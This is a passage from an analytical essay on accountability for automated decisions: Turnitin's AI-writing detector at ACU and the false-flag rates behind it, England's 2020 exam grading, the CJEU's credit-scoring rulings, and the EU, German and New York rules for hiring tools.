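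The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else, so ACU probably confirmed no more than 600 breaches that didn't involve AI. If those were half of all confirmed breaches, it confirmed at most 1,200, a fifth of the referrals. It dismissed another quarter, which leaves more than half unaccounted for. Some of these may have ended in a finding of "poor academic practice", which ACU doesn't treat as misconduct, or changed category during the investigation. Or the internal figures may be too high, as Broadley says. ACU could resolve this by publishing its own total.

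The figures count referrals, and one student may account for several, so even if they are accurate, they don't show that ACU falsely accused 6,000 students. A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500 dismissals, but it's unclear how many of those were AI cases. ACU says it also dropped cases for lack of evidence, so a dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent.

### An essay marked 84%

One of the students ABC interviewed was in the final year of a paramedic degree. Turnitin's detector gave his essay a score of 84% and highlighted almost all of it in blue. According to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*, the score is the share of an essay's ordinary prose that the detector attributes to AI. It is not the probability that the student cheated.

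ACU told its staff that Turnitin's AI detector makes this judgement with 98% confidence. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* describes 98% as a threshold that the tool's own scores must reach before it flags anything, and adds that universities want more detail on how Turnitin calculates it. A detector that reports 98% confidence can still be wrong far more than 2% of the time, so measuring its error rate requires testing it on essays of known origin.

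According to ACU's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* (2023), lecturers could see the score but students couldn't. Under ACU's misconduct procedure in 2023, a lecturer reviewed the essay and the software's report, could informally ask the student to clarify, and had five working days to refer the case to an Academic Integrity Officer, an academic with time set aside for such work. If the officer thought the allegation had substance, the student received the relevant documents and had ten working days to reply.

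ACU's officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and for their internet search histories. The paramedic student told ABC that "they're not police," but that people facing the cost of repeating a unit do what the university wants. He sent dozens of pages. When he asked for more evidence against him, he received a copy of his essay, identical to Turnitin's report but without the highlighting. Broadley says ACU no longer asks for notes and search histories.

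A student could request an interview, but the officer who investigated the case usually decided it too. The student could bring a supporter who was not a lawyer, but the supporter could argue the case only if the officer invited them to. A committee of three people who had not been involved in the investigation handled cases that might need a heavier penalty, such as exclusion from the university.

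The deadlines in the procedure add up to 30 working days, or six weeks, but the procedure set no limit on how long an officer could investigate before telling the student. ACU told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement, and cited high volumes of referrals and too few staff. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld", as the procedure required when a case was still open at the end of the study period. She believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate nursing job. That is hard to verify, but withholding her results was in practice a penalty imposed before anyone had decided the case, like Uber's temporary blocks. Broadley has said that ACU regrets the effect of the delays on some students.

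The students in ABC's report said that ACU eventually cleared them, so they had nothing to appeal. Under ACU's *Student Appeals Policy*, students who lose can appeal only by showing that staff broke a published rule, that the penalty was inconsistent with the rules, or that there is new information nobody could reasonably have had earlier. They have to supply all the evidence from the first stage. Arguing that the officer was wrong about who wrote the essay apparently isn't enough.

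### Turnitin's advice and ACU's practice

Turnitin tells customers not to punish a student based on its AI writing score alone. ACU (2023) passed a similar warning on to its staff in April 2023, two weeks after Turnitin released the detector. Turnitin's help page *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* also recommends using the score to start a conversation about the student's writing.

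| | Turnitin's advice | ACU's guidance and rules | What students and documents describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the score | Never the sole basis for action against a student | Never the sole evidence for a referral | ACU regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone |
| First step | Talk to the student | Look for other signs of AI, and ask the student informally if necessary | An email from a generic address headed "Academic Integrity Concern" |
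| Who decides | The instructor | An Academic Integrity Officer, or a committee in serious cases | University staff, often after months |

Broadley says that ACU immediately dismissed any case where the score was the only evidence. That could be true even if ABC is right, because an officer might dismiss such a case on the day he opened it, months after the lecturer referred it. But Broadley's statement also implies that lecturers were referring cases that the guidance told them not to refer.

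The guidance made it easy to add weak evidence to a detection score. ACU's staff page *General Academic Integrity matters* lists correct grammar, fewer typing errors and bland expression as signs of AI use, but all three are common in the work of careful students. A lecturer who attached the score and a note about the good grammar would have complied with the rule against using the score as the only evidence, but would have learned almost nothing new. The page also lists invented references, which are much stronger evidence because anyone can look them up.

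The rule might not have helped a student on appeal, because ACU put it in staff guidance rather than in the misconduct procedure. The procedure listed detection software as one source of evidence a lecturer could submit.

Turnitin's main safeguard is human judgement, which is also unreliable at identifying AI writing. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) cites one study in which experienced teachers recognised only 38% of AI-generated texts, and another in which markers missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. A lecturer who has just seen a high score is also prone to automation bias but, unlike the detector, can ask the student to explain the argument.

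Nobody involved in the paramedic student's case could fully explain the 84%. A plagiarism report shows the matching source, so the lecturer and student can compare the texts, but an AI report has no source to compare. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* gives this as a reason for not switching the detector on. Turnitin knew how its model worked but not how the student had produced the text, and it says it makes no finding of misconduct. The lecturer and the officer had only the highlighted text. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, told ABC that final responsibility falls on the person teaching the class, but shouldn't.

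The student knew he had written the essay but had to prove it. ACU's 2023 procedure didn't state who carries the burden of proof or how strong the proof must be, and neither does its current *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure*. The University of Sydney has to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Sydney also tells staff not to infer guilt from silence or missing drafts. Drafts are also weak evidence of innocence, because AI tools can generate them.

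ACU switched off the detector on 17 March 2025, nearly two years after its first warning to staff. ACU (2025) described the switch-off as a pilot. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA, reports that ACU's reasons included concerns about the detector's reliability, the AI text it missed and its opacity to students. Unauthorised AI use remained misconduct, and lecturers could still refer cases without a detector score.

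### How many flags are wrong

In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, says the detector wrongly flags less than 1% of fully human-written documents, counting only scores of 20% or more. The error rate for individual sentences is about 4%.

Suppose students hand in 10,000 honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes 100 wrong flags, however many other students cheat. But the share of all flags that are wrong depends heavily on the amount of cheating. If students also hand in *n* essays written by AI and the detector flags a fraction *d* of them, that share is 100 ÷ (100 + *d* × *n*).

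| AI-written essays, in addition to 10,000 honest ones | Wrong flags if the detector catches 90% | Wrong flags if it catches 50% | Wrong flags if it catches 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 17% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 4% | 20% |

Bassett and colleagues (2026) assumed the 90% rate in a similar calculation. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) cites that calculation in recommending that its staff avoid AI detectors. The two lower rates come from a 2024 experiment described in the same document. Turnitin's detector correctly identified about 50% of AI texts, but only about 8% after the researchers disguised them with simple tricks such as adding spelling mistakes. Newer versions of the detector may do better.

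A university can't know which row of the table applies to it. Turnitin reported that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). That figure is close to the one in the row with 1,000 AI-written essays, where nine in ten flags are correct if the detector catches 90%. So the claim that most flagged students are innocent may well be false. But Turnitin's estimate comes from its own detector, and some of those students may have had permission to use AI.

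A flag that is right nine times in ten easily meets the standard of "more likely than not", but a university that treated it as sufficient proof would also find the 100 honest students it flagged guilty of cheating. That is a strong reason to require evidence about the particular student.

Turnitin's false alarm rate of 1% is also compatible with ACU's dismissal of a quarter of its referrals, because Turnitin's figure is a share of honest essays and ACU's is a share of accusations. If 333 AI-written essays are submitted with the 10,000 honest ones, a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays flags about 300 of them along with 100 honest ones, so a quarter of its accusations are false.

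A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows over a degree. If each honest essay has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who writes one for each of 24 units has a 21% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁴ = 0.214). In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students with certain writing styles. Mount Royal University cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers but almost none by American schoolchildren.

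An overall error rate can hide such a difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of 9,000 essays by native speakers and 5.5% of 1,000 essays by non-native speakers. That makes 45 and 55 false flags, so the overall rate is still 1%, but non-native speakers, who wrote a tenth of the essays, receive more than half of the false flags.

### Tests and rulings in 2026

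In a test published in June 2026, Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, submitted 81 essays to Turnitin's AI detector. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that the detector flagged none of the fully human-written essays. The sample is too small to confirm a false-alarm rate below 1%. Even if all 81 essays had been human-written, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of such essays would have had about a one in five chance of flagging none.

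The detector did worse on essays that mixed human and AI writing. It often overstated the AI's share when the true figure was between 15% and 40%, and consistently understated it when the figure was between 70% and 100%. A student who had used AI for a few paragraphs could therefore appear to have used it for more. Josh Johnston, a vice-president at Turnitin, replied that essays with more AI writing still got higher scores, and that the company deliberately lets some AI text through to limit false accusations.

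Courts have begun to hear these disputes. Turnitin's detector rated an essay by a student at Adelphi University in New York as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors rated it as entirely human. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the finding against the student, according to The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026). The conflicting results are a good reason to distrust the 100% rating, though a student who tries enough detectors will probably find one that rates an essay as human.

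The student ombudsman for England and Wales has published summaries of six complaints involving alleged AI use. In one case, described by Library Learning Space, an autistic student given a mark of zero argued that the detection software was biased against their writing style. In its guidance, the ombudsman tells universities to consider whether detectors are biased against disabled students and those whose first language isn't English.

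Many accused students never reach a formal finding. *Over a Dozen Universities Using AI to Catch AI in Cheating Cases* (Bergin, 2025) includes an interview with a former University of Melbourne student who gave up four marks to avoid one because she was too scared to argue further. The university would not comment on whether it encouraged such admissions. If innocent students settle, a university's dismissal rate understates how many false accusations it makes.

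Australia has no national approach to AI detectors. EU law lists some educational uses of AI as high-risk, but Australia's regulator permits detectors and advises against relying on them alone. Washington State University prohibited using a detector's result as the only evidence of cheating, yet between 2023 and 2025 its review board dismissed a third of its AI cases because they had no other evidence. The university cancelled its detector in February 2026. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes a wider move away from detectors in the United States.

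The University of Melbourne still sees significant benefits in the detector, according to its page *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, but suggests concentrating on scores of 20% or more. There is a case for keeping the detector, since lecturers without one may accuse students on instinct, and honest students lose out when others get away with cheating. Borek (2026), a senior director at Turnitin, argues for clearer university policies on AI in *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*. Clearer policies would help students who don't know what is allowed, but not students the detector flags even though they followed the rules.

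The University of New England in Australia changed its assessments instead. It switched off the detector in February 2026 because it now lets students use AI freely in learning tasks and checks their knowledge separately under controlled conditions. This removes most of the need to guess who wrote an essay. But the controlled tasks need supervision and can't easily replace a three-week research essay.

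### England's exam grades in 2020

Governments can divide responsibility for a decision too. England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to devise replacement grades and keep the national results similar to previous years'. Schools estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual designed a formula, and the exam boards applied it and issued the grades.

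For most classes, the formula calculated what share of a school's pupils should receive each grade:

share this year = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade, *q* is the share predicted from this year's pupils' earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the previous pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record.

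Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got the top grade in history, an A*. If the prediction rises from 10% to 15% and every pupil has earlier results, 15% of this year's pupils get an A*, or three in a class of 20. The pupil the school ranked fourth can't get one, even if her teacher estimated an A*. In very small classes, the boards used the teachers' estimates, which tended to help private schools.

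A-level pupils, most of them aged 18, received their grades on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, after street protests and a similar reversal in Scotland, Ofqual and the government let pupils have the teacher's estimate wherever it was higher.

The reversal came quickly largely because the decision was so visible. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning, and schools could compare those grades with their own estimates. Ofqual published the formula that day, so critics could explain why a strong pupil at a historically weak school had lost a university place. Ministers could also reverse every result with one announcement. ACU, by contrast, accused students individually and in private, so they couldn't tell how many others had been accused. ABC reported the totals only in October 2025, seven months after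 the university had dropped the detector.

Public pressure doesn't show whether grades are accurate. The teachers' estimates were generous, and the share of A-levels at the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%. Publishing the formula didn't settle who was to blame, either. Ofqual had followed the minister's instruction to prevent grade inflation, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant soon left their posts, while Williamson kept his for another year.

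## Credit scores and the European court rulings on who makes the decision

Unlike Ofqual, credit agencies usually keep their formulas secret, and the banks that buy the scores generally can't explain them. If a bank rejects someone because of a low score, the agency can say that the bank made the decision, while the bank can say that it only relied on the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled twice on what rejected applicants can demand and from whom.

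### A refusal that neither company would explain

SCHUFA is a private credit agency with data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It sells banks and other businesses a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. To calculate the score, SCHUFA groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as those others did.

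The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

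### Article 22 and the gap in protection

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Uber drivers relied on in Amsterdam, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

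The CJEU split the rule into three conditions. There must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's score was, since software produced it. It must also significantly affect the person, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held on 7 December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

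The second condition matters most for human oversight. The court asked whether a human took part in calculating the score, not in refusing the loan. A bank employee could have read OQ's application and signed the refusal, and SCHUFA's score would still have been solely automated. Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam court had looked instead at the final decision, and driver 3 lost on this point because someone at Uber had interviewed him.

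The CJEU reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a "lacuna in legal protection". SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and even if the bank owed her one, it generally wouldn't have the information to give it. Judge Lin was worried about a similar gap in the Workday case, but she closed it by treating the provider as the employer's agent, while the CJEU held that SCHUFA itself made the decision.

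The ruling did not grant OQ a loan or settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute provided a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it did, because the statute regulated only the use of scores, not their creation. Without an exception, SCHUFA's ordinary business would be unlawful wherever its customers relied strongly on its scores.

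### How anyone proves strong reliance

The CJEU did not say how strongly a bank must draw on a score to meet the test. It took "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's findings, and elsewhere wrote that the score plays a "determining role". A bank that refuses 97% of people with low scores presumably meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70% does.

Even a high refusal rate can exaggerate how much a bank relies on credit scores. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply for loans and the bank refuses 950 of them. But 900 of the applicants earn too little for the loan they want, and the bank would have refused them whatever their score. It refuses 50 of the other 100. If it refuses only 10% of people with good scores and sufficient incomes, a low score raises the risk of refusal from 10% to 50% among people who earn enough. That is a large effect, but the bank still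 refuses far fewer than "almost all" of the low-scoring applicants who could afford the loan.

Only the bank has the records needed to work out whether the credit score was decisive, while the applicant has one letter. The GDPR may help her a little, because it requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it processes personal data lawfully. A court could reasonably infer that the agency has to prove its scores are not decisive, and that the applicant doesn't have to prove they are. The CJEU mentioned the GDPR requirement but didn't apply it to the question of who has to prove this.

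Under this test, the same score can also have a different legal status depending on how a bank uses it. If an agency sends the same score to two banks, and one automatically rejects everyone below 40 while the other treats the score as one factor among ten, the agency has made a decision for the first bank and perhaps only supplied information to the second.

### The burden on the score maker

Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency as well as the lender. An agency can fairly object that it may break the law because of something a customer later does that it cannot see. Chang's test for software providers has the same weakness.

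The objection is less persuasive for credit agencies than it first appears. They sell scores so that customers can decide whom to lend to, and they could use their contracts to require each bank to report how it uses the scores, or to forbid it to refuse anyone on the score alone. The objection is more persuasive for a company that makes a general-purpose language model. That company may be several contracts away from the decision, and it has not calculated anything about the applicant until someone else runs the model on her data.

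### Hiring rankings and AI summaries

The reasoning probably extends to some hiring tools. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports.

Suppose software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications. For the other 360, the ranking determines the outcome, and the employer's system can probably show that nobody opened their files. Strong reliance is harder to establish if the recruiter reads all 400 applications with a rating of "low" or "good" beside each. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment also had the CVs and still mostly followed severely biased advice, which a court might call strong reliance.

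The GDPR puts these duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. SCHUFA is a controller because it collects data on people for its own business. A provider of hiring software often handles applicants' data only on the employer's behalf, which would make the employer the controller. The ranking could then be an automated decision that the employer has to explain. Unless its contract obliges the provider to help, the employer would have to do so without being able to see how the model works, which is much the same gap that the CJEU wanted to close.

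AI summaries fit the test badly. A low score points towards refusal, so a court can count how often refusal follows. The summary of the Iranian woman's asylum interview has no value that is high or low, and a caseworker could read it and still grant her claim. A lawyer could argue that a sentence about her two different dates evaluates her reliability, which is one of the GDPR's examples of profiling. But she would still have to show that the caseworker drew strongly on a sentence she has never seen. It would be easier if the summary ended with a label such as "credibility: low". (British courts don't have to follow the ruling in any case, because it came after Brexit.)

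### What a meaningful explanation contains

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate.

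CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that ruling. The city refused on the grounds that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the judges noticed that the score the agency had disclosed showed very good credit standing, even though the operator had turned her down as a bad risk.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which it gave different data the same value. The agency would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

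In February 2025 the CJEU took a different approach, holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Because the explanation is meant to let them contest the decision, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company can't refuse an explanation because the process is too complicated. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain to someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

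A made-up example shows why this can be more useful. An agency starts everyone at 50 points, adds 3 for each year with the same bank, and subtracts 15 for each missed payment and 4 for each credit application in the past year. A customer with five years at her bank, one missed payment and three applications scores 50 + 15 − 15 − 12 = 38. The agency could tell her that she would have scored 53 without the missed payment. If she never missed a payment, she would know to dispute that record. She could understand a formula this short without that explanation, but a real model may combine hundreds of factors.

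She still doesn't know whether a score of 53 would have got her the phone. Suppose the operator accepts anyone with 45 points or more. With one credit application instead of three, she would have scored 46 and got a contract, but with two she would have scored 42 and still been refused. Only the agency knows why she scored 38, and it may not know the threshold the operator applied. If the operator also held a late bill against her, the agency's account could be accurate and still not explain the refusal. She needs explanations from both companies, and the CJEU's ruling dealt with the agency's.

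An explanation that is easy to understand can also be hard to check. CK noticed a problem only because the good score contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a plausible but false account, she could hardly have detected it without the material the expert wanted. The CJEU did hold that if the two results actually differed, the agency must explain why. It also distinguished the explanation from CK's right to see her own data, which she could use to look for errors and to get the profile the agency had prepared for the operator.

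### Who weighs the trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had each decided what was too secret to disclose. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh each case.

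This is a sensible compromise. A judge might let CK know which factors counted most against her while keeping the exact weights from the agency's competitors. Staff at a data protection authority have a duty of secrecy and, unlike CK, can compare the explanation with the model. But the procedure is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first win in court and the CJEU's ruling, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long.

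The right to an explanation also applies only to solely automated decisions, as the Uber drivers found. (The EU's AI Act has a separate right to explanation without that condition.) Together, the two rulings help applicants meet this condition. Because a score can count as the decision, a bank can't defeat the applicant's claim against the agency merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

### Germany's new scoring law

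Germany responded to the first ruling by adding § 37a to its data protection act. The section creates an exception to Article 22 for both creating and using scores. Parliament passed it on 17 April 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026), and it took effect on 20 November. The Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text and official reasons.

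In return, agencies may not base scores on a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts, or on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. On request, they must disclose the data and criteria they used, the relative weight of the most influential criteria, how informative the score is, and who received it. They must keep this information for a year. Companies told the government that they had sometimes kept such data for a much shorter time.

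As worded, these duties apply to anyone who creates scores for decisions about contracts, however much the bank relies on them. An applicant in Germany therefore seems able to get an explanation without proving that the bank relied strongly on the score, which is the most awkward part of the CJEU's test for her.

Some of the explanations may not help applicants much. The committee suggests using a Gini coefficient to show how informative a score is. This coefficient measures how well a scoring system separates people who pay from people who don't. Few applicants will know what it means, and it describes the whole system rather than one person's score. The committee also recommends comparing the applicant's score with those of other parts of the population, which is easier to follow.

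People can still challenge each company only over its own decision. OQ could ask someone at SCHUFA to review her score, but SCHUFA can't grant the loan, so she would have to go back to the bank if the score were corrected. She could also ask someone at the bank to review the refusal, but they couldn't recalculate the score. The committee's cost estimate assumes 20,000 challenges a year at 15 minutes each, including the time to find the data and write a reply. Fifteen minutes is enough to correct a debt recorded against the wrong person, but probably not to reconsider whether the model treats an applicant fairly.

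Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, said a February draft still failed to create legal certainty, and criticised the ban on address data in particular. In committee, the opposition party AfD argued that because the law leaves the consent exception in place, borrowers will consent to the use of banned data in return for better terms. That seems a real risk, at least for anyone who badly needs a loan.

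The CJEU may still restrict what data credit agencies receive. In September 2025 a court in Lübeck asked it whether businesses may pass customers' data to these agencies in bulk without the customers' consent, according to a paper from the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its draft would have allowed automated decisions under listed conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. It would also have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then have defended automatic refusals more easily, even if its staff could have read the applications.

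The Commission presented the change as a clarification, and the listed conditions would have stayed much the same. But AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the change abandoned the general ban. The wording mattered because the CJEU had relied partly on Article 22 being a prohibition when it decided the 2023 case.

Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were doubtful too. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the change had been removed from an early compromise text. The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Until they adopt a new text, Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

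## Statutes and proposals that assign duties along the chain

The European credit cases took years to settle what one company owed one applicant. Legislators can instead assign duties to everyone in the chain before anything goes wrong. Several have done so for hiring software, but they disagree about which duties each party should have.

Suppose a company with hotels in Vienna, New York, Denver and Los Angeles buys a résumé ranker. The software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on skills, experience and unbroken employment, then combines the scores using weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Managers complain that new hires leave too soon, so the company's IT staff change the weights to 50%, 20% and 30%. They also stop recruiters from seeing applicants whose total is below 70.

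One applicant took two years off to care for her father. She scores 80 for skills, 80 for experience and 20 for unbroken employment. The provider's weights would have given her 74 (48 + 24 + 2), but the new weights give her 62 (40 + 16 + 6), and no recruiter sees her application. The provider tested the ranker with its own weights, and the IT staff never checked whom the new weights would exclude, although women take such breaks more often than men.

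The table shows who has each duty under four sets of rules. New York City's law has applied since 2023. Colorado's law and California's privacy rules are due to start on 1 January 2027, and the EU's duties for hiring tools in December 2027.

| | EU AI Act | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for bias | Provider, before sale | Employer, through an independent auditor | Nobody | Nobody, though tests count as evidence in a discrimination case |
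| Inform applicants | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer, if no human is really involved |
| Oversee | Provider designs the controls, employer supplies the people | Nobody | Employer, if a rejected applicant asks and it is commercially reasonable | Nobody, but real human involvement removes the privacy duties |
| Keep records | Both, with logs for at least six months | Employer publishes a summary of the audit | Both, for three years | Employer, for four years |
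| Explain a rejection | Employer | Nobody | Employer, within 30 days | Employer, on request, if no human is really involved |
| Who lacks access | Provider can't see the employer's settings; employer can't see the model | Employer may need the provider's data | Employer may not receive what the provider calls a trade secret | Employer may not know how the model produced a score |

### The EU AI Act

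The AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk and gives the provider most of the technical duties. Before selling the ranker, the provider must assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the ranker works and write instructions for customers. The hotel group must follow those instructions and monitor the results.

Neither company is clearly required to test the new weights. The provider can't see its customers' settings, but it chose to make the weights adjustable. In steps of ten percentage points, three weights can add up to 100% in only 66 ways, so the provider could test every combination automatically. It still wouldn't know who applies to these hotels or where the hotel group sets its cut-off. The group knows both, but as a private company it is exempt from the Act's duty to assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights before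 using it. That duty falls mainly on public bodies.

The two companies also share responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the ranker so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. Under Article 26, the group must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter in Vienna could have all three and still not help the applicant, because the software hides her application. For oversight to help her, the provider would have to let recruiters open hidden applications, and the group would have to require recruiters to read some of them.

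Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, it covers decisions that a human made using the system's output. The group could tell the applicant that she scored 62, that the cut-off was 70, and that unbroken employment made up 30% of the total. The group could give this useful answer without the provider's help, but it would need that help to explain why her skills were worth 80 rather than 90.

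These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The proposal to rewrite Article 22 is in a separate part of the same package.

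Article 86 is outside the chapter the EU postponed, so an applicant could argue that the article already applies. The group could reply that the rules classifying its ranker as high-risk don't apply yet.

The amendments may make testing easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they include a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This removes an obstacle, because nobody can check whether a ranker disadvantages an ethnic group without data on ethnicity.

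### When an employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes the system's purpose.

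The IT staff probably haven't crossed that line, because the provider built the weights to be adjustable. They might cross it by retraining the ranker on the hotel group's past hiring decisions. They would more clearly cross it by writing a system prompt that tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, because that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool. A prompt of a few sentences could then make the group responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of a system it didn't build.

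The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a chatbot company whose customer ignores the warning, but it also gives every such company a reason to include the warning, whatever it knows about how customers use the product. The employer then has all the duties but little of the information it needs to perform them.

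### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 puts every duty on employers and employment agencies. The hotel group must have an independent auditor test the ranker no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants at least ten business days in advance. Many providers commission audits anyway because customers want them, but an employer whose provider refuses to supply data may have to stop using the tool.

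The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each category score above the median. The group's cut-off of 70 may be well above the median, so the audit could miss a gap in pass rates. An employer is also allowed to rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, most of whom may have kept the provider's weights.

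The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a very poor result has still complied. Pressure to improve has to come from embarrassment or from rejected applicants using the figures in a discrimination case.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since many may not use such tools. Others may have decided that theirs are exempt, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions. The hotel group's ranker is covered because nobody reads the applications that score below 70. If recruiters glanced at every application, the group could argue that the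 ranker is exempt.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, and even a good helpline would be of little use to applicants who received no notice.

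### Colorado's move from prevention to explanation

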